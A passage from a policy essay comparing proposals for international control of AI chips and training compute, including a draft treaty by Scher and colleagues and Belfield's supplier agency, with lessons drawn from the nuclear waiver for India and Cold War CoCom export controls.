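Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

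Under Article I, only parties could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI turns this into rules for trade:

| Item | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
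| Other advanced chips and equipment for making them | No restriction under Article VI | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The draft treaty in the last row covers far more than AI chips. It counts a chip as advanced if it was made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A non-party could still buy these chips, but a body set up by the treaty would have to authorise and track each sale.

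Article VI treats renting more leniently. It would not stop a company in a non-party from using chips in a member's data centre, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. According to the accompanying commentary, members could go further if necessary and cut non-parties off from rented chips, or even from finished AI models used over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 already restricts large-scale renting, but only for companies from certain countries.

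Members would have to accept much more inspection than under Belfield's plan. Within 120 days they would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors, sealed cameras and measurements of electricity use would then show what the chips were doing. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. The Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, could overrule the technical body.

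The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive inspections. The paper also suggests a special arrangement that would let Taiwan, an important chipmaker, accept the same obligations without formally joining. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities.

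Other non-parties would regain a normal supply of chips by joining and accepting monitoring, which is intended as an incentive to join. Joining would not automatically give a country access to chipmaking equipment, because the country might build factories and then leave the agreement. The United States and China would both have to approve each sale of equipment.

Besides refusing supply, a member with credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence could, under Article XII of the draft, use cyber sabotage, seize chips or attack militarily as a last resort. Except in urgent cases, it would first try other measures, such as economic sanctions or visa bans. The authors point out that India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and argue that the world could not tolerate even one such failure with superintelligence.

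### Objections and replies

Refusing chips encourages buyers to smuggle them, develop methods that need fewer of them or make their own. Belfield agrees, but argues that existing export controls already do this, and that in 2024 smuggling was fairly minor and independent production was years away. His argument looks weaker now because the United States considers diversion serious enough to require licences for five more countries, and China has restricted imports of a chip it was allowed to buy.

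Critics of the 2025 tiers also warned that countries that were denied American chips would turn to China. This is a problem for Belfield's proposed agency, which he expects to consist of American allies, without China. It would matter less under the MIRI draft, because China would be a member and would have to refuse the same buyers.

Both schemes would also create a hierarchy. Belfield expects complaints like those about the NPT, particularly from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the 2024 export controls did not. The MIRI draft gives two countries control over everyone else's supply. The draft defends this as a reflection of their actual power over AI and says that other states could join the council later.

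Better methods may also reduce the need for chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, or about a week on 16 H100 chips. A non-party could then manage without large imports. The draft would ban research that leads to such improvements, but the ban would bind only members, who would have to rely on sanctions or force against non-parties. Belfield likewise concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if advanced AI no longer needed so much computing power.

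The MIRI paper also considers whether tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. It acknowledges the risk but considers it smaller than the danger of letting a private company build superintelligence, which might leave ten people or fewer in control of it. This argument persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Governments that doubt it would see the burden of inspection more clearly than the benefit.

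Neither proposal has the political support it would need. Belfield says his institutions may take years or decades to build and that governments need not commit soon. The MIRI proposal acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, but also argues that delay will make chips harder to track as more countries acquire them.

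## What does the Indian case imply for a group of compute suppliers?

A compute-supplier group, an equivalent of the NSG for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, is hypothetical, as is the AI agreement whose members it would favour. One of the group's members would probably eventually want an exception for a powerful partner that refused the common conditions, as the United States did for India. The group would start with more leverage than the NSG had, because so few companies can make the goods, but it would find it harder to check how buyers used them. Its members would also still have the incentives that led to the waiver.

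### How chips differ from uranium and reactors

| Feature | Nuclear supplies to India | AI chips | Suppliers' leverage over chip buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Many countries sell uranium and several build reactors | One to three companies at many steps of production | Stronger |
| Loss of value | Reactors run for decades and uranium keeps | Newer chips overtake old ones within a few years | Stronger over companies, less so over governments |
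| Home production | India built reactors and mined uranium, with difficulty | China makes AI chips, but most countries cannot | Stronger, except over China |
| Remote use | Hardly practical | Customers can rent chips in another country | Stronger if every host applies the same rule, otherwise weaker |
| Control after sale | Inspection, and the power to stop fuel | Very little so far | Weaker |
| Inspectorate and treaty | The IAEA and the NPT | Neither | Weaker |

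India protected itself against another fuel cut-off by stockpiling uranium. Belfield argues that a buyer of AI chips could not do the same, because technical progress makes each generation of chips uncompetitive within years or even months. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, so it has to keep meeting the suppliers' conditions.

This leverage is more limited than that of uranium suppliers, because a chip keeps working after its supplier cuts off the buyer, whereas a reactor eventually runs out of fuel. Chips lose value only relative to newer ones, and as methods improve, the same cluster can train a more capable system every year. A threat to withhold the next generation would therefore worry a company that competes for customers much more than a government that wanted one particular dangerous system and already had enough chips to build it.

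Buyers can also stock up when they see restrictions coming. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, reports that Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips and lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, after the United States had announced its controls and before its partners announced theirs. The machines matter more in the long run because, as Scher and colleagues point out, a chip usually lasts only a few years, but a factory can make chips for many. Selling chipmaking equipment is therefore more like selling an enrichment plant than selling fuel, and the supplier has little leverage after delivery.

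China has already made some progress toward supplying itself. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, could not get the newest lithography machines, so it used older ones to make fairly advanced processors. Working with weaker chips is expensive. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who estimated in 2023 that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more export-approved chips to match 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s. India faced a similar disadvantage when it built its own small reactors. Most other countries have no chip industry to fall back on, so compute suppliers have much more leverage over them than nuclear suppliers ever had over India.

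Russia's offer to sell India electricity from floating power stations is the only nuclear parallel to the remote use of chips, and it is a weak one. Chip suppliers can easily keep the chips at home and rent out time on them. The host can watch what a customer does and cut off access at once, which no reactor exporter could do. But the arrangement works only if all hosts set the same conditions. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would use weak rules to attract customers, as tax havens do.

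A supplier can do little about chips once they have left its territory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical means of governing chips. Export controls and physical inspection are usable today, but meters that count a chip's operations and switches that disable it unless the supplier renews a licence still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

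Buyers would resist the switches even if they worked. India insisted on a right to take "corrective measures" merely because suppliers might stop sending fuel, even though the IAEA has never been able to shut down any country's reactors remotely. Some engineers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but according to Ansari nobody has worked this out in detail. Chips are also easier to smuggle than nuclear material, because they fit in a shoebox and don't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border.

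The missing institutions would take time to build. Belfield notes that the IAEA's members did not settle the model agreement for full-scope inspection until 13 years after the agency was founded. One advantage of starting without a treaty is that the drafters of an AI agreement could write terms that a state with advanced AI can accept, whereas India could not join the NPT without disarming.

### Inspecting every large data centre

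A supplier could ask to inspect only the data centres that contain its own chips, which would be equivalent to item-specific safeguards. Full-scope inspection would cover every large data centre in the country, including military ones and those with domestically made, second-hand or smuggled chips.

Inspecting only imported chips has the weakness that critics of the waiver saw in India's uranium imports. Suppose a country runs commercial AI services on 50,000 chips of its own. It imports another 50,000, opens them to inspectors and moves the commercial services there. The inspectors find nothing wrong, and the country can use its own chips for work it wants to hide. In India, the shortage of uranium limited this effect. Computing work is easier to shift than uranium because it travels over a network. The country would free fewer of its own chips if demand for its commercial services were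 growing, because new customers would use some of the imported chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a full-scope rule. Each member would file a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Members would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a member could not write off chips and keep using them.

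Inspectors would still have to find the clusters that a government left off the register. The table combines the paper's judgements about detection with a calculation of how fast a hidden cluster could work. The calculation starts from the paper's figure of 7.3 days for 16 H100s to perform 10²² operations. It assumes that large clusters are as efficient, which errs towards overstating their speed.

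| Hidden cluster, in H100 chips | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Becoming quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |

Inspectors would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips to enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and they probably could not. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny. Inspectors enforcing that limit could concentrate on sites with thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. A stricter limit therefore requires inspectors to search more of a country, and any limit will have to fall as training methods improve.

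Scher and colleagues suggest that members might begin with the most visible sites, declaring data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This schedule would give inspectors time to prepare, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide a smaller cluster time to do so.

Full-scope inspection of a country would also miss the computing that its companies rent abroad. Ansari models a case in which someone divides the training of BLOOM, a large language model, into 58 separate jobs. Each job is small enough to escape attention, so hosts would have to compare customer records to notice the full training run. Suppliers would also have to decide whether to open their own data centres to inspection. If they exempted themselves, buyers would complain of the same unequal treatment as under the NPT.

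### An exemption in numbers

Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that ten suppliers decide by consensus and one of them, the sponsor, would gain 50 points from exempting a valued partner. The exemption would weaken the rule by making other buyers more resistant to inspection, and each of the ten suppliers, including the sponsor, would lose 8 points as a result. The sponsor would still be 42 points better off, but the group as a whole would lose 30 points (a gain of 50 minus losses of 80).

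The sponsor can also put 20 points of pressure on whoever blocks the exemption, through blame, lost favours and calls from its head of government. If several members refuse, the 20 points are split among them.

| Members refusing together | Loss to each if they refuse | Loss to each if they consent | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | Consent |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | Consent |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8 | Refuse |
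| 6 | 3.3 | 8 | Refuse |

Any member can veto the exemption and save the group 30 points, but a member that vetoes alone loses 20 points from the pressure put on it, compared with 8 if the exemption passes. If each of the nine members decides separately, the exemption therefore passes. Objectors hold out only when each one's share of the 20 points is smaller than the 8 it would otherwise lose, which requires at least three objectors.

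Three objectors are still easy to split. If the sponsor offers one of them a concession worth 2 points, that objector loses 6 points by consenting, compared with 6.7 by refusing. Once it consents, the other two face 10 points of pressure each and consent as well. The sponsor gives up 2 points to gain 42. Something like this happened in Vienna in 2008, when a modest change in the text satisfied the Netherlands and Norway, and the remaining objectors gave way overnight.

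The result changes if the objectors commit beforehand to accept or refuse only as a bloc, because the sponsor then has to satisfy all of them at once. Six objectors would lose 48 points by consenting and 20 by refusing, so they could demand concessions worth 28. If the sponsor loses a point for each point it concedes, it can cover this from its 42. A bloc of eight would demand 44, which is more than the sponsor has, so the exemption would fail.

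A bloc might do better to improve the exemption than to stop it. If its members won a clause that halved the damage to the rule, the ten suppliers would lose 40 points between them and the sponsor would gain 50. The group would then gain overall from the exemption, but the other nine would still lose unless the sponsor compensated them.

Objecting is also easier in a smaller group. If only five suppliers shared the original damage of 80 points, each would lose 16, and two objectors would be enough to hold out. Only about five states matter for chips, which is encouraging. But the example assumes that objectors can share the pressure. A leading supplier that can punish each objector separately, with tariffs or doubts about military protection, may impose the full 20 points on every one, in which case they gain nothing by objecting together.

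### The record of CoCom

The Indian waiver is a single, unusual case. CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports, offers a partial check on lessons drawn from it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on which technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Like the NSG, CoCom rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty.

Members could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was short. According to Lind and Mastanduno, exceptions rose to thousands a year during the thaw of the 1970s. The United States let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for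 more exceptions, other members did too, and some sold without asking.

One CoCom violation led to another. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. The machines that Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. France defended its sale by saying that the equipment was only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well". China's defence of its reactor sales to Pakistan was more legalistic, but it also came after another member had stretched the rule.

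CoCom's members also once resisted the United States together successfully. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that contained American technology. Several European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. These governments had large contracts at stake and shared the consequences of defiance, whereas the six objectors in 2008 had little to gain commercially.

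It is hard to say whether the controls achieved their purpose. An official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The two estimates disagree about the size of the original lead, and both come from the department with the strongest interest in strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did, because Soviet factories could not make good use of the technology they obtained. Chinese companies can make good use of the technology they obtain.

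Unlike the NSG, CoCom existed to weaken an enemy and offered it no way to regain supply by accepting inspections. Its exceptions also covered single sales rather than a whole country. But the two groups' rules eroded in similar ways. A leading member that wanted exceptions for itself had trouble refusing them to others, and rules that depended on each seller's judgement became looser with use.

### Design choices and their costs

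The NSG's members discussed general criteria for supplying states outside the NPT only when India, Israel and Pakistan were the obvious applicants, so every criterion seemed to favor or exclude one of them. A compute-supplier group could set its criteria when it was founded, such as inspection of all clusters above a set size and a law against passing chips on. A sponsor would then have to show that its partner met them, and could not simply call the partner unique, as Condoleezza Rice did with India. But the group would have to accept unwelcome applicants that qualified, and published criteria would show governments how to get chips without joining the agreement. The founders could also already guess who the candidates were, so they would have to agree on the criteria before any particular sale was worth billions.

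In 2008, the six objectors failed to get a rule that would suspend trade automatically after a breach, so the group as a whole stops trading only if every member agrees. In the numerical example, the sponsor would lose 42 points if the exemption ended, so it would veto a collective cut-off under almost any pressure. If trade stopped automatically, the sponsor would need every member's consent to restart it. It could again press the objectors one by one, but they could now cite the breach.

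Such a clause needs a trigger that nobody can plausibly dispute. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable signal. Turning away an inspector or failing to deliver a register on time would be a clearer trigger. Even with a clear trigger, a partner might reject the whole agreement over the clause, as India was prepared to do. Suppliers with large contracts might avoid recording a breach. Chips already delivered would also keep running.

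Staged supply would suit chips better than it suited reactors. India got access to the whole market on a single day, when most of its civil reactors were not yet under safeguards. Data centres receive chips in batches, so suppliers could release each batch after inspectors had accounted for the last one, and withhold chipmaking equipment until the end or refuse it altogether. A partner that stopped cooperating would keep only what it had already received. The drawback is that a slower, less attractive offer gives the partner more reason to develop its own chips or buy Chinese ones. The partner might also hoard early deliveries, and the suppliers' companies would lobby to bring the later stages forward.

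The waiver has no end date. An exemption that lapsed after three years unless all members renewed it would require the sponsor to win their consent again. No government would buy a reactor on those terms, because a reactor needs fuel for decades, but three years is a fair part of a chip's working life. The sponsor would pressure small members at every renewal, though, and buyers would face uncertainty. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, describes how shifts in American policy have already made planning difficult for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Members could reduce the uncertainty by announcing in advance what they would assess at each renewal.

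Exceptions written into the rule need specific numbers, because Russia and China easily stretched the NSG's vaguer exceptions. A compute-supplier group could list every exempt contract on the day its rule takes effect, giving the data centre, number of chips and expiry date for each. The numbers would become outdated quickly as chips improve, so members would often have to renegotiate them.

A group with too few exceptions might also lose members. The Biden administration let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China with some restricted technology, and Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the administration put the coalition's unity ahead of strict controls. That may well have been the right choice, since South Korea and Taiwan could have done more damage outside the coalition than those factories did.

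Of the five choices, supplying in stages looks the most practical. A supplier can do it without the other suppliers, and it still works if they later fail to agree on how to respond to a breach.

### Including a powerful non-party

Many supporters of the waiver would object that these safeguards assume an exemption mainly does harm. In their view, the NSG gained from partly including India, because keeping it out had not stopped its weapon programme and the waiver opened more of its reactors to inspection. A state with its own chips and AI companies would likewise continue its AI work outside an agreement, and could sell to countries that the suppliers had refused. On this view, inspecting some of its data centres is better than inspecting none.

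The argument is strongest for China. Belfield acknowledges that including all the main AI developers in one forum could stop them from undercutting each other on safety. He still expects an agency to form without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and the allies' fear of espionage. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that a formal bloc against China could hold. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about a tenth of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea might decline to join if Washington forced it to choose.

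Strict export controls can also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very lax ones let evasion continue. The suppliers' best policy lies between the two, which leaves room for a conditional offer.

However, inclusion is useful only if the conditions cover the activity that worries the suppliers. A government could copy India's separation plan by opening its commercial data centres to inspection but not those of its army and intelligence services, and the suppliers would then learn little about its military AI.

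The suppliers would also have to decide whether to offer a partner only supplies or a vote as well. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia, which has since obstructed updates to the control lists. India got supplies but no vote in the NSG, so it could not block the stricter rule of 2011. It would be better for a compute-supplier group to offer supplies before a vote, even though the partner will resent it.

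The timing of an offer to include a country probably matters more than its form. The United States made little use of India's fuel shortage when it bargained. Chip suppliers will likely lose leverage as manufacturing spreads, and Ansari describes their opportunity as a closing window. A strict offer made early therefore has a better chance of success than a generous one made after the country has learned to produce its own chips.

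### If the leading supplier breaks the rule

The United States is better placed than any other supplier to enforce a common condition on chip exports, or to ruin it. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but by August it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals (Lind and Mastanduno). In May it also withdrew its worldwide system of country tiers for chip exports. Chatham House concludes that controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority issuing the licences, and finds that this arrangement would be difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

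In the Hyde Act of 2006, the United States, a leading supplier, barred its own president from starting nuclear trade with India until the NSG had agreed by consensus. The members of a compute-supplier group could put a similar condition into their national laws, so that a government that wanted to sell outside the rule would first have to persuade its legislature. This would slow down a president who wanted to trade chips for minerals, but it would not stop him if the legislature agreed.

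The other suppliers have some power of their own, because the United States cannot at present make the best AI chips without Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. Russia, by contrast, could build a reactor in India and fuel it without help. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle refuse to contribute to chips for a buyer that only Washington had exempted. But they rely on the United States for their defence, and American export law covers many of their products, so most of the pressure would come from Washington. The European governments that defied Washington in 1982 also relied on American protection, but they were defending their right to sell, whereas refusing to sell would cost Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean companies money.

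A more modest precaution is to make sure the leading member isn't the only one that controls the group's information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists, among other mechanisms, a central register of who owns AI chips and where they are. If every member held a copy and received the inspectors' reports, the remaining members would still know where the large clusters were on the day the United States left. But they would have lost most of their power to withhold chips, and the register would become more out of date with every new shipment.
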